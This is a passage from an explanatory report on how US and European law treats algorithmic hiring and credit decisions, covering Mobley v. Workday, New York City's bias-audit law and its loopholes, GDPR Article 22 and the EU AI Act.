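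Since 21 July 2026, the federal regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has excluded disparate impact, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. A lender with an approval ratio of 0.60 therefore faces little risk of action by the federal regulator unless it treats applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. But it is unclear whether courts will accept the regulator's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 2015.

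Some states are moving in the other direction. Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to cite their use of AI as a defense against a discrimination claim, as Mills reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells recruiting software to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. The plaintiffs also accuse Workday of training its AI on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday disputes this and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject.

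Mobley's rejections are weak evidence of discrimination on their own. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 8 offers per 100 applications. With so many applicants and so few offers, some people will face very long runs of rejections regardless of how the software screens them.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. At that stage, the plaintiffs only had to plausibly allege that they were in a similar position, and certification only meant that potential members would be notified. More than 15,000 people have joined.

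In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law, including claims against Workday for applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also let one plaintiff argue that the tools use signs such as medical leave as proxies for disability. But Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she dismissed a claim about discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. In July 2026, in the latest ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law.

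None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate. The plaintiffs have asked to bring a class action covering race, sex, age and disability, and Workday has asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI assessed most of the people who joined the case. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the features probably did not cause most of the rejections. But most applications fail anyway, so such a comparison could miss a substantial effect.

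The plaintiffs have struggled to get data that could settle the matter. Workday points out that the data they obtained do not include age, so their expert did not analyse it. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman and colleagues describe a ruling that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The court also found that Workday does not control its customers' applicant data, so it need not hand them over. These rulings support the point that applicants are badly placed to find a less discriminatory model. They also give firms a reason to test for bias through their lawyers, who can keep the results private.

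### What New York City's bias audits measure

A public audit avoids the problem of privilege. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. An employer with the selection rates from the loan example would have to publish a ratio of 0.60 but could keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum.

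The law does not require the auditor to examine age or disability, two of the characteristics at issue in the Workday case. The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool finds good workers. Even an employer that selected applicants by lottery would get a ratio close to 1.0. A low ratio is ambiguous too, because the audit compares groups whose qualifications may differ, unlike the paired-résumé tests described earlier.

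Comparing how many men and women score above the median can miss a gap among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is then 1.0. If the employer interviews the top 100 scorers, and these are 80 men and 20 women, the same ratio for interviews is 0.25.

The city's rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers, which can also hide a gap. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Using the same tool, one selects 500 men and 250 women, and the other selects 250 men and 500 women. Each employer has a ratio of 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 1.0. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research that found a tool can pass an aggregate audit while still systematically screening people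 out.

Few employers appear to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of 391 employers' websites that found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, but Mills cites a December 2025 audit in which the state comptroller criticized its enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had also received only two complaints about such tools in two years, which is unsurprising if applicants don't know when employers use them.

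### The European rules

European law prohibits indirect discrimination, a close counterpart of disparate impact, and also regulates automated decisions. The most important rule for individuals is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if a law authorises them, they are necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

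These rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer genuinely considers each case, Article 22 does not apply, even if the officer usually follows the model. In 2023 the European Court of Justice narrowed this exception by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of how such a system actually used their data, which a bare formula does not provide.

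The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates organisations more than individual decisions. It classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing as high-risk. Their developers must check training data for bias, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers, lenders and public bodies that use such a system must assign competent reviewers with the authority to intervene, and tell people that the system helps to decide about them. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the risks to fundamental rights before they start using it. The Act sets no maximum disparity between groups, so a developer can meet these duties and still have to choose between equal error rates and predictive parity.

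The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, lending and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Rights and duties

These rules differ in whether the person affected can use them or has to rely on the organisation and its regulator.

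| Rule | What a person can do | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Sue over disparate treatment or disparate impact | Justify a practice that causes a disparity |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Obtain the specific reasons for a refusal, or sue over disparate treatment | Avoid using protected characteristics against applicants |
| Local Law 144 | Read the notice and the published audit, or complain to the city | Commission a yearly audit and publish a summary |
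| GDPR, Article 22 | Demand human intervention and contest a solely automated decision | Have a permitted ground for automating the decision |
| AI Act | Ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision, or complain to a regulator | Check data for bias, keep records and arrange human oversight |

Job seekers in the experiment described earlier valued an audit less than an appeal. However, a published ratio of 0.60 could help an applicant with the first step of a disparate impact claim if the audit covers the employer that rejected her.
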